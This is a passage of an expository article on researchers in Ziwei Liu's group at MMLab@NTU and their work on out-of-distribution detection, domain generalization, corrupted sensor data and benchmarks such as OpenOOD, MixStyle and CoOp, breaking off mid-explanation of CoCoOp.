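# Ziwei Liu's students and postdocs at MMLab@NTU and their research on reliable computer vision

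## The four researchers, their ties to Ziwei Liu, and the problem they shared

Ziwei Liu is a computer vision researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, video and other sensor data, such as which objects a photograph contains, how far away they are, or whether somebody has altered the picture. Computer vision systems learn from examples, and they often fail on inputs unlike those examples. Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou, Lingdong Kong and Rui Shao, who studied or worked with Liu in the early 2020s, each studied one form of this failure. Yang studied objects of classes that a model has never learned, Zhou studied familiar objects in an unfamiliar style or setting, Kong studied sensor data degraded by weather or faulty hardware, and Shao studied doctored media. Yang and Kong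 were Liu's students, while Zhou and Shao came to NTU as postdocs after earning doctorates elsewhere.

### Liu, MMLab@NTU and S-Lab

Liu took his PhD between 2013 and 2017 at the Multimedia Laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), under Xiaoou Tang and Xiaogang Wang. According to his homepage, he was then a postdoc with Stella Yu at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research fellow with Dahua Lin back at CUHK before joining NTU. MMLab@NTU's *The Team* dates the fellowship from 2018 to 2020. He is now an associate professor in NTU's College of Computing and Data Science.

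Chen Change Loy directs Liu's research group, MMLab@NTU, and Liu is one of three faculty members on its roster. Loy was a research assistant professor at the CUHK laboratory from 2013 to 2018, so he and Liu overlapped there during Liu's doctorate.

S-Lab's name also appears on many of the group's papers. NTU set up this laboratory in 2020 to work on computer vision, language processing and related fields "in partnership with academic, industry, and government organizations", according to NTU's *S-Lab for Advanced Intelligence*. Loy is its principal investigator. The funding comes partly from industry. In the acknowledgements of a 2022 paper, Yang, Liu and their co-authors thank NTU, Singapore's Ministry of Education and a government fund for industry collaboration projects. They also thank unnamed "industry partner(s)" for cash and in-kind contributions.

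The partner is probably SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. According to NTU's *Welcome Message* page, the two signed a memorandum of understanding on 29 June 2018. In SenseTime's announcement, an NTU vice president describes a partnership "to set up a joint research centre". Two SenseTime researchers co-authored the 2022 paper, and Shao worked at the company for some months in 2021. None of these documents names SenseTime as S-Lab's sponsor, so this is an inference.

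### What each of the four was to Liu

| Researcher | Role at NTU | Dates | Supervisors at NTU | Training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingkang Yang | PhD student | From January 2021 | Liu | Bachelor's degree in telecommunications (2017), joint programme of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Queen Mary University of London; began a PhD at Rice University in 2020 |
| Kaiyang Zhou | Postdoc | By September 2021, until 2023 | Liu and Loy | PhD, University of Surrey, under Tao Xiang |
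| Rui Shao | Postdoc (research fellow) | 2021–2023 | Liu and Loy | PhD, Hong Kong Baptist University (2017–2021), under Pong C. Yuen |
| Lingdong Kong | Research master's student | Before his PhD; at the National University of Singapore by October 2023 | Liu | Afterwards PhD candidate, National University of Singapore, under Wei Tsang Ooi |

Yang is the clearest example of a student Liu trained. He left Rice because of the pandemic and visa problems and moved to MMLab@NTU, where he was still listed as a PhD student in early 2025.

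The two postdocs, Zhou and Shao, had two supervisors, Liu and Loy. Loy's alumni list, in MMLab@NTU's *Team*, gives Zhou's topic as "Domain Generalization and Data-Efficient Learning" and Shao's as "DeepFake Detection". Yang and Kong are not on the list. Shao had been working on related problems for years. His CV lists a 2019 paper on recognising fake faces, such as masks held up to a camera, under conditions not seen in training, and a 2020 paper on defending classifiers that may encounter unknown classes.

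Kong's tie to Liu is the easiest to overstate. His NVIDIA staff profile, *Lingdong Kong*, describes him as a former master's student who worked with Liu and as a PhD candidate supervised by Ooi. In 2025 Kong won a fellowship for doctoral students, which Liu's *Services* page lists under "Students' Achievements", perhaps because the two kept publishing together.

### The closed-world assumption and four test images

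A conventional image classifier relies on the closed-world assumption that the images it receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Liu co-wrote, calls such images in-distribution (ID) and images from any other distribution out-of-distribution (OOD).

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. For each new image the network computes one score for cat and one for dog, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

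p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog))

The formula has no term for "neither", so the probabilities for cat and dog always add up to one. If a photograph of a car produces a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 4, the output is "dog" with a probability of 95%.

Yang and colleagues classify the ways the assumption can fail using a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the images and Y is their labels. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of classes stays the same, as when the animals look different but are still cats and dogs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds the condition that the relation between image and label, P(Y | X), does not change. In semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training.

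The survey's formula for semantic shift is P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P′ is the distribution in use. Read literally, the formula is too loose, because it also covers changes in how often existing classes appear, as when an animal shelter takes in more dogs than usual. *Beyond Binary* classifies such changes separately, as label shift. Yang and colleagues' stricter working rule for OOD detection excludes them by requiring that the OOD images share no labels with the training data.

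Corruption is a covariate shift with a physical cause. Weather, motion or a failing sensor degrades the input, but the correct label stays the same. Manipulation is different because somebody has deliberately altered an image, or the text beside it, to mislead. The task is then to determine whether the item is genuine, however ordinary it looks.

The first example, a pencil sketch of a cat, is a case of covariate shift, and the right output is "cat". Domain generalization, Zhou's field, is the attempt to make a model accurate on such images without training on any of them. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. For medical images, they accept a model that classifies only inputs exactly like its training data and rejects the rest.

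With a photograph of a car, the shift is semantic, and none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. The classifier should decline to answer or pass the image to a person. OOD detection, Yang's field, is the task of recognising such cases. A *sketch* of a car combines both shifts. The survey's recommendation still applies, so the model should reject the sketch because it shows a car, regardless of the pencil lines.

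The fogged photograph of a dog is a corruption, and the right output is still "dog". Researchers disagree about what else the system should do. Some want it to detect covariate shift and reject the image, since accuracy tends to fall under such a shift. Yang and colleagues call that goal controversial because it conflicts with the effort to make models generalise. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes and finds a use for detecting each. One detector could flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, and another could flag that night has fallen and performance may suffer. Much of the conflict disappears if the system can warn without refusing, for example by outputting "dog" and reporting that visibility is poor. If the fog is so thick that nobody could make out the animal, declining to answer is the only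 sensible response on either view.

In practice, detectors confuse the two axes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely so heavily on changes in appearance that they easily mistake covariate-shifted images of known classes for OOD ones. Such a detector could reject both the car and the cat sketch.

The last case is a genuine photograph of a cat with a false caption, such as one that places the animal in a flood it was never near. The photograph is in-distribution, and the classifier is right to label it "cat". The falsehood lies in the pairing of picture and text, so only a system that takes in both can find it, and that system should flag the pair and point to the false words. Yang and colleagues list image forensics among the uses of sensory anomaly detection, which means the detection of covariate shift. That covers a retouched face but not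 an untouched photograph with a false caption, so Shao's subject falls only partly within the framework that suits the other three.

### Two meanings of "OOD"

The group's own papers do not use "out-of-distribution" consistently. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for detection methods, mean new classes. For image classification they require that OOD images share no label with the training set, and they took images of known classes out of their OOD collections. (One of their nine benchmarks is an exception. It consists of factory products with defects such as scratches, where the class is known and only the surface differs.)

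In *RoboDepth*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023) study depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is. They use "OoD" (out-of-distribution) to mean images corrupted by simulated fog, blur, noise and other damage, 18 types in all. A depth model outputs distances and has no list of classes, so they could not define the term by objects of unknown classes.

The fogged dog is OOD in Kong's sense, but in OpenOOD's classification benchmarks it still counts as a dog. A method also does well in OpenOOD when it separates the OOD images from the rest so that a system can refuse them, whereas a model does well in RoboDepth when its depth estimates stay accurate on the OOD images. A claim that a model is "good at OOD" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which ability is meant.

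Later writers have kept the terms but changed what they cover. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, adopts the framework of Yang's survey but matches semantic shift with OOD detection and covariate shift with anomaly detection, whereas in the survey anomaly detection covers both types of shift.

### How the projects worked, and who wrote them

Several of these projects follow one pattern: define a setting, build a benchmark for it, release the code and run a public challenge. Kong's depth work included every step. He and his co-authors classified the corruptions, built three test sets, published the tool that generates the corruptions and opened a competition that drew more than 100 teams. *The RoboDepth Challenge* (2023) reports that entrants could not use any of the benchmark's 18 corruptions in their methods. If a model had trained on the same artificial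 fog, its score would be a poor measure of how it handles unexpected weather. Liu did not co-author the RoboDepth benchmark paper, but he helped organise similar contests later, including RoboDrive and RoboSense at two robotics conferences.

Yang's work on unknown classes began with how the problem was defined. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) criticizes existing benchmarks for sorting images into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) by the dataset they came from. A cat from another dataset counted as OOD even if cats were a known class, and a method earned credit for rejecting it. The paper re-sorts the images by what they show. OpenOOD followed a year later with public code for 35 methods. The challenge that Yang's team opened in July 2022 was on a separate topic, scene graphs, which describe a picture as a set of objects and the relations between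 them.

Zhou's best-known NTU project fits the pattern less well. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented CoOp in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. CoOp adapts a model trained on images and text by learning a few input vectors in place of hand-written prompts. Their contribution was the method, which they tested on 11 existing datasets. They released the code, and Shao also links to code from his homepage for his papers on manipulated media.

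Releasing code was already S-Lab policy, though Liu may also have encouraged it. According to NTU's library guide *S-Lab for Advanced Intelligence*, the lab is committed to sharing data, demonstrations and code on public platforms so that others can check and reuse them.

Yang and Zhou worked together closely, on both unknown classes and prompts. CoOp has four authors, all at S-Lab, listed as Zhou, Yang, Loy and Liu. OpenOOD has sixteen, with Yang first, Zhou twelfth and Liu last as corresponding author. Zhou is also second author of Yang's survey. NTU's *Publications* (2023) lists a sequel to CoOp by the same four people, as well as two scene-graph papers that Yang led and Zhou co-wrote.

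Kong and Shao were less closely connected to Yang and Zhou. Kong is the first author of three conference papers on NTU's list for 2023, and Shao is the first author of one. Neither Yang nor Zhou co-wrote any of them, and Liu is the last author of all four.

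## Jingkang Yang: recognising inputs that belong to no known class

Yang worked on getting a classifier that knows only cats and dogs to notice that a car is neither. Most methods keep the classifier and add a second step. A scoring function S turns each image x into a number that rises as the image looks less familiar, and a rule compares that number with a threshold λ:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, treat the image as out-of-distribution (OOD), which here means that it shows a class absent from training;
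- if S(x) < λ, treat it as in-distribution (ID) and output the classifier's label.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states the rule in this form and lets λ depend on the application. A wildlife survey can tolerate a few wrong labels, whereas a hospital may prefer to have a person check many more images. Nearly all the research is therefore about S.

### Two scores that can disagree

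The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2017. It is the probability that the classifier gives to its favourite class. If z₁, …, z_K are the raw class scores, or logits, then

MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A low value counts as a sign of an unknown class. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same logits differently:

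E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here a *high* energy signals an unknown class. It is easier to work with the negative of the energy, called the log-sum-exp, because then a low value is the warning sign for both scores. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and rabbits, and two images produce these logits:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | MSP | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 7.8, 1) | 0.55 | 8.60 |
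| B | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3.09 |

A system that rejects images with an MSP below 0.7 rejects A and accepts B, while one that rejects images with a log-sum-exp below 5 accepts A and rejects B.

The identity log MSP = z_max − log-sum-exp links the two scores. Adding 5 to every logit raises both z_max and the log-sum-exp by 5, so the MSP doesn't change. The MSP thus depends only on the gaps between the logits, while the log-sum-exp also depends on how strongly the image activates the classes overall. Image A could well be a small fluffy dog that resembles a cat. It is hard to classify but plainly one of the known animals, and the energy score handles it better. Image B activates "cat" weakly and the other classes hardly at all, which could happen with a car. This reading isn't guaranteed, because a car with the right textures could produce large logits and pass both tests.

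### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD image as less familiar than a randomly chosen ID image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. At 76%, the detector puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. In the original OpenOOD benchmark, Yang and colleagues count ID images as the positives, so FPR@95 is the share of cars the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the cats and dogs. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of cats and dogs the system rejects when it rejects 95% of the cars. Switching the positive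 class doesn't change AUROC, but it means the two papers' FPR@95 figures measure different errors.

Neither metric reflects how rare unknown objects are. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show something unknown and the rest show cats or dogs, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known animals wrongly rejects 495 of them. Even if the system also rejects all 100 unknown objects, about five in six of its rejections are mistakes.

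On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the energy score has an AUROC of 89.47%, compared with 85.23% for the MSP, when the unknown images are easy to tell apart from the known classes. On harder images the two methods perform almost equally, at 75.89% for the energy score and 76.02% for the MSP.

### Sorting out the neighbouring problems

When Yang started, several research communities were working on versions of this task under different names. His 2021 survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put these versions into one framework, which the OpenOOD benchmark used a year later.

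Anomaly detection usually treats all the training data as one "normal" class and ignores any class labels. In factory inspection, for example, a system learns from images of flawless bottles and then flags a broken one. Open set recognition uses the labels, because the system has to sort images into several known classes as well as detect images that belong to none of them. Researchers typically test this by splitting the classes of one dataset. For instance, they train on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and hold back the other four as the unknown ones.

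OOD detection has almost the same aim as open set recognition, and Yang and colleagues say the two differ only in their evaluation protocol. In OOD detection, researchers train the classifier on a whole dataset and take the unknown images from other datasets. The detector they add should not reduce the classifier's accuracy on known classes. Using whole datasets makes the tests larger and more realistic, but datasets differ in many ways besides the objects they show, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset an image comes from.

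A method scored on telling datasets apart may learn traces of how each dataset's makers resized or compressed their images. Yang's 2021 paper on semantically coherent OOD detection (SCOOD) addressed that loophole by re-sorting the test images by content. The paper also proposed a training method, UDG, which uses clustering to filter out images that probably show known classes from an extra unlabelled set, then trains on the rest as examples of the unknown.

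### OpenOOD in 2022

OpenOOD applied the clean-up across the whole field. It had nine benchmarks: one from anomaly detection, four from open set recognition and four from OOD detection. Of its 35 methods, 22 were designed for OOD detection, and the rest came from the neighbouring fields and from work on model uncertainty. For the benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the team removed 1,207 images from one OOD collection because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and 1,305 from another. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they removed 2,502 images from the first collection.

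The team also split the OOD datasets by difficulty. Near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, such as CIFAR-100 photographs of other objects given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD images, such as handwritten digits, also differ in style. Some older benchmarks had become so easy that scores exceeded 99%, and a detector could reach such scores using differences in style alone.

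Post-hoc methods, such as MSP and the energy score, compute a score from a finished classifier, while other methods need a new round of training. Yang and colleagues found that post-hoc methods were generally no worse, which was the most important result for practice. Someone with a trained classifier could therefore add a competitive detector without retraining. One of the best post-hoc methods, KNN, measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation.

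The team ran each method once, so some small differences may have been luck. It also lacked the computing power to test training methods on ImageNet. PixMix, which got the top near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 (93.1%), does require training. It is a form of data augmentation that trains the classifier on altered copies of its images.

The next version, 1.5, corrected a more serious flaw. Methods that learn from extra OOD images had been trained on images of the same classes that later appeared in the test, which Zhang and colleagues said "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". Yang's UDG was among the methods that had benefited. In 2022 it led KNN on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, by 91.9% to 90.5%. Once training and testing used separate classes, KNN led by 90.64% to 89.91%. Other details of the set-up also changed, so the overlap may not explain the whole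 reversal. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, UDG also reduced the classifier's accuracy on known classes to 68.11%, from 86.37% with ordinary training.

### Version 1.5 and the cost of accepting fogged dogs

Jingyang Zhang of Duke University led version 1.5, with Yang as second author and Liu among the co-authors. This version focuses on image classification, covers 40 methods and reports three training runs for most experiments, but only one on ImageNet-1K.

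The larger tests qualified the 2022 finding about training. On CIFAR-10, the best methods that change the training beat the best post-hoc scores by about two points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images, but on ImageNet-1K the post-hoc methods did better. ASH, which prunes and adjusts the network's internal activations before computing a score, had the best post-hoc results on ImageNet-1K, with 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.27% on near-OOD images, almost 13 points below the plain MSP. Users therefore cannot expect a detector to keep its rank when they move to a different dataset.

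All these figures come from tests in which the known classes look much as they did in training. Version 1.5 also includes full-spectrum tests, in which the detector must reject unknown classes but still accept known ones whose appearance has changed (covariate shift). For these tests, the team added three collections to the ID test data: 10,000 images with artificial corruption such as blur or fog, a set of artworks and other renderings, and new ordinary photographs of the same classes.

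Most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K in the full-spectrum test. The MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to its earlier score. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, dropped the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%, and overtook the MSP. The best combination, at 69.66%, paired a post-hoc score called SHE with AugMix, a training technique that blends several altered copies of each image.

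The classifier's accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%, once the shifted images were included. This makes the detectors' results harder to judge, because full-spectrum AUROC penalises a detector for flagging a dog in fog even when the classifier would have called it a cat. Flagging that image would spare the user a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something new. That argument works if a flag means "unknown class", but the test measures the wrong thing if a flag means "do not trust this label".

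### Contaminated test sets and a mismatched question

The data cleaning in OpenOOD did not settle whether the test images really belonged to no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, inspected the OOD collections commonly used with ImageNet and found serious faults in most of them. In some collections, more than half the images contained an object from a known class.

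In a milder case, suppose one in ten "unknown" images actually shows a cat. A perfect detector would treat those images like any other cats, so its AUROC would be about 95%. A worse detector could score higher by rejecting those cats because they came from another dataset.

Bitterwolf and his co-authors built a replacement, NINCO, by checking images individually. Zhang and colleagues adopted its 5,879 images as one of their two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. This partly answers the criticism, but they also kept older collections, such as the texture photographs in the far-OOD group.

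*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem that better test images would not solve. A classifier learns whatever features separate its training classes, but it is not trained to learn what sets those classes apart from everything else. In the paper's example, an aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so the classifier may label it with confidence although it looks like neither animal.

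Scores based on uncertainty therefore mistake images that are hard to classify for images of unknown classes, as the MSP does with image A. Scores based on distance make a similar error, because an unusual picture of a known class can lie far from the training images and an unknown object can lie close to them. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, combined scores and training on outliers do not fix this mismatch. They also find that generative models, which try to learn the distribution of the images directly, have fundamental limits of their own.

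The benchmark results fit much of this account. Near-OOD detection lags well behind far-OOD detection, and detectors flag unfamiliar-looking dogs as unknown. In version 1.5, training on outliers helped mainly when the outliers resembled the test images. But the far-OOD score of 95.74% shows that a detector can be useful without directly testing whether an input belongs to a known class, as long as the unknown objects look very different from the known ones. The criticism applies most strongly when a system has to reject something that closely resembles a known class.

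### Medical images and questions with no right answer

OpenOOD did not standardise the field at once. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, even after the first version had come out. Outside researchers have still built on it. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), a group in Regensburg, Germany, extended its code for medical imaging in *OpenMIBOOD*. They kept its division of images into covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD, applied it to 14 medical datasets and tested 24 post-hoc methods. The findings from everyday photographs did not carry over to the medical images. The extension suggests that OpenOOD is useful as a tool, but the results are a reason not to rely on its rankings outside the datasets that produced them.

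Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, changed what "unknown" means. A model such as CLIP was probably trained on many images of cars, so a car is not new to it. An object instead counts as unknown if it is missing from the list of class names that the user supplies. In an early test in version 1.5, CLIP, which had not been trained on ImageNet, detected far-OOD images much better than a conventional classifier did, but neither was clearly better on near-OOD images.

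Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) revise the 2021 framework accordingly in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. Atsuyuki Miyai of the University of Tokyo led the survey, and Liu is again a co-author. The team concludes that some of the neighbouring fields have become less active or merged, and that OOD detection and anomaly detection are the main remaining challenges.

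Models that answer questions about images have no fixed list of classes at all. For these, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, a test of whether a model withholds an answer when none is right. They altered multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark in three ways. With a photograph of a dog and the question "Which animal is this?", the changes would look like this:

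- **Absent answer:** the options are cat, horse and rabbit.
- **Incompatible answer set:** the options have nothing to do with the question, such as Monday, Tuesday and Friday.
- **Incompatible question:** the question does not fit the picture, such as "What colour is the car?"

A model that refused every question would do perfectly on these items, so the main metric gives credit only if the model also answers the original, solvable version correctly. This involves the same trade-off between accepting and rejecting as before, but without a score or a threshold. Most models of the time struggled to some degree, including GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images. The team tried changing the prompt and training the models further, and found that both approaches had limits. The results are for models from 2024 that are long out of date, but the test's design still applies to newer ones.

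### EgoLife and Synvo AI

Yang later moved from work on unknown classes to work on assistants that remember a person's life. He is first author of *EgoLife* (2025), for which six people lived together for a week and recorded about 300 hours of their days with camera glasses. The project includes a retrieval component, EgoRAG, for questions whose answers may lie far back in the recordings. *EgoLife* won a Distinguished Paper Award from EgoVis in June 2026, according to MMLab@NTU.

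Jingkang Yang co-authored two papers from April 2026 that apply the idea to computer files. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), led by Zhe Yang, contains more than 2,000 real files, arranged as the computers of three fictional users, and 581 questions about them. The best system tested scored 48.3% on questions about a user's habits and preferences. In *FileGram*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such habits from how people read, edit and organise files, using data mostly from AI agents playing 20 invented users. Their own memory system scored 59.6%, while rival systems scored no more than about 50%.

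Synvo AI, a company spun out of MMLab@NTU that sells memory software to businesses, cites both papers as part of its research foundation. It says its product has the highest reported score on FileGram's benchmark, but some of the benchmark's creators list Synvo AI as an affiliation, so the score is not independent evidence.

In a release of 16 December 2025, Synvo AI (2025) names "Dr. Jake Yang" as chief technology officer and Chen Change Loy, the director of MMLab@NTU, as chief strategy officer. The release does not give Jake Yang's full name, but he is probably Jingkang Yang, given the surname, the laboratory and Jingkang Yang's part in the research behind the product. The two April papers list Jingkang Yang under NTU's S-Lab alone and Loy under both S-Lab and Synvo AI. In a release of 18 June 2026 about a US$1 million investment, Synvo AI (2026) names Loy as chief technology officer. That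 release does not mention Yang or explain the change.

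## Kaiyang Zhou: domain generalization and learned prompts

Zhou worked on cases like the pencil sketch of a cat, where only the appearance is new. A domain is a kind of picture, such as sketches, cartoons or images from one camera.

Domain generalization is stricter than domain adaptation about what data a developer can use in training. In domain adaptation, a developer who wants a classifier for sketches can train it on labelled photographs and paintings together with unlabelled sketches. In domain generalization, the developer has no sketches until the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, consider domain generalization the best approximation to real use, where conditions change in ways nobody foresaw.

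### MixStyle

One remedy is to train on more domains, but collecting them is expensive. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, created new styles inside the network by mixing the styles of existing training images. (This Yang is Yongxin Yang of the University of Surrey.)

An image network turns a picture into a stack of channels, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. In the early layers, the mean and spread of a channel's values carry much of the style, such as colour and texture, while the arrangement of the values carries the content. For an image x, MixStyle works as follows:

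1. Compute the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of each channel.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which strips out most of the style.
3. Pick another training image x̃, from a different domain if the domains have labels, and draw a random weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. Mix the two images' statistics: γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃) and β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃).
5. Rescale the stripped channel with the mixture:

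MixStyle(x) = γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

Suppose one channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a photograph of a cat, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 for a cartoon. With λ = 0.25, γ is 2.5 and β is 5. A spot in the photograph with the value 3 becomes 7.5, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The photograph therefore keeps the cat's outline and the label "cat", but its style is closer to the cartoon's.

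Zhou and his co-authors drew λ from a distribution in which about four draws in five fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so an image usually keeps nearly all of its own style or takes on nearly all of the other image's. They applied the step in about half of the training passes and switched it off for testing.

Their main test was PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth and repeated this for each domain. MixStyle raised the average accuracy of a standard network from 79.5% to 83.7%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 69.2% to 75.9%, while accuracy on photographs stayed near 96%. When the team also inserted MixStyle in the last block of the network, where the features encode the class more than the style, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, below the unmodified network's.

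Zhou did this work before he joined NTU. The paper, from April 2021, lists his affiliation as Surrey and has his doctoral supervisor, Tao Xiang, as last author. Its experiments ran on Dassl, Zhou's 2020 software toolkit for this kind of research. A longer version, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), also uses unlabelled images, which extends the method to domain adaptation. Zhou wrote his survey of domain generalization with Liu and Loy, but also with Xiang, and the MixStyle paper seems to cite it, so he had probably begun it before his move.

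### The DomainBed objection

By then researchers already had reason to doubt that specialised methods helped at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, at Facebook AI Research, had built DomainBed, a shared test program with seven datasets, and used it to compare nine training algorithms. One was ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the images from all the training domains and minimises the average error. After 45,900 training runs, they concluded that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. ERM reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published result they found.

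Tuning caused much of the trouble. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and a developer who has no sketches cannot test which settings work best on them. Some researchers did not report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain to do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

MixStyle was not among the nine algorithms, and its 83.7% isn't comparable with DomainBed's 85.7%, which came from a larger network. Zhou and his co-authors compared networks of the same size with and without MixStyle, so the gain of about four points is evidence that it helped in that setting. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain with a larger network and DomainBed's heavier data augmentation.

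### CLIP and the meaning of "unseen"

The debate changed when researchers began building on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart.

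To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns prompt i into a vector wᵢ, and the image encoder turns the image into a vector f. CLIP then compares them by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

p(class i) = exp(cos(f, wᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, wⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ, learned in training, controls how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. If τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.28 for cat and 0.24 for dog, the probability of "cat" is 98%. Adding a rabbit class requires only another prompt, with no rabbit pictures or retraining. Classification without task-specific training images is called zero-shot.

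CLIP does well on sketches and paintings, but it was trained on web images, which include many of both. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training CLIP models from scratch. They trained one model on 57 million natural images from a web collection, after filtering out sketches, paintings and similar renditions, and another on an equally large random sample of the same collection. On cleaned test sets of renditions, the first model scored 17.81% and the second 39.58%. The first did slightly better on natural images, so its training data were not generally worse. The gap on renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, which suggests that CLIP's success with sketches comes largely from having seen sketches in training.

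In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024, revised 2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues studied the effect of training such a model further. They measured how closely each test image matched the text for its correct label before the extra training. The best single method reached 84.7% on well-matched images but only 57.1% on poorly matched ones. Some of the poorly matched images are harder, often because the object is small. Even a model trained on the test domain scored 75.8% on them and 91.0% on the well-matched images. But the best method trailed that model by about 19 points on the poorly matched images and only 6 on the others, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

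Extra training could still help on the poorly matched images, where the original model scored 48.1%. Ordinary training, DomainBed's strong baseline, scored 47.0% on them and also did worse than the original model across the full test sets. Much of the benefit of specialised methods now comes from preserving what the model had already learned.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) similarly concludes that the domains in the standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and that the tests may be too easy for CLIP because its training data contained similar material. It proposes instead training CLIP further on ImageNet and then testing it on a wider range of domains, with new classes as well as new styles.

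### CoOp and CoCoOp

Zhou's NTU work began with a practical nuisance, which is that CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. On one dataset of everyday objects, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points. CoOp, short for Context Optimization, replaces the search for good wording with training. The text encoder turns each word into a vector anyway, so CoOp drops "a photo of a" and puts M adjustable vectors in its place:

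tᵢ = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cᵢ]

Here cᵢ is the vector for the class name, and all classes share the same v₁ to v_M. If g is the text encoder, g(tᵢ) replaces wᵢ in CLIP's formula. Training adjusts only the context vectors, to raise the probability of the correct class. With four vectors, this changes 2,048 numbers and leaves CLIP's roughly 150 million unchanged. The learned vectors don't correspond to readable phrases. For a dataset of pets, the nearest words included "fluffy" and "paw", but the sequence made no sense.

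Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets, ranging from general objects to pets, aircraft, textures, human actions and satellite images. They trained it on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class and evaluated it on the full test sets. On average, CoOp clearly outperformed hand-written prompts with two images per class and led by about 15 points with 16. The gain exceeded 45 points on satellite images but was under 5 on ImageNet.

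All the classes in those tests had training images. In a follow-up, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) split each dataset's classes in half, trained on 16 images per class from one half, and tested on each half separately. The model received the names of the classes it had not been trained on, so they were not "unknown" in the sense of OOD detection.

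CoOp did badly on the new classes, so the team proposed CoCoOp, or Conditional Context Optimization. It adds a small network h, which takes the image's features and outputs one vector. CoCoOp adds this vector to every context vector:
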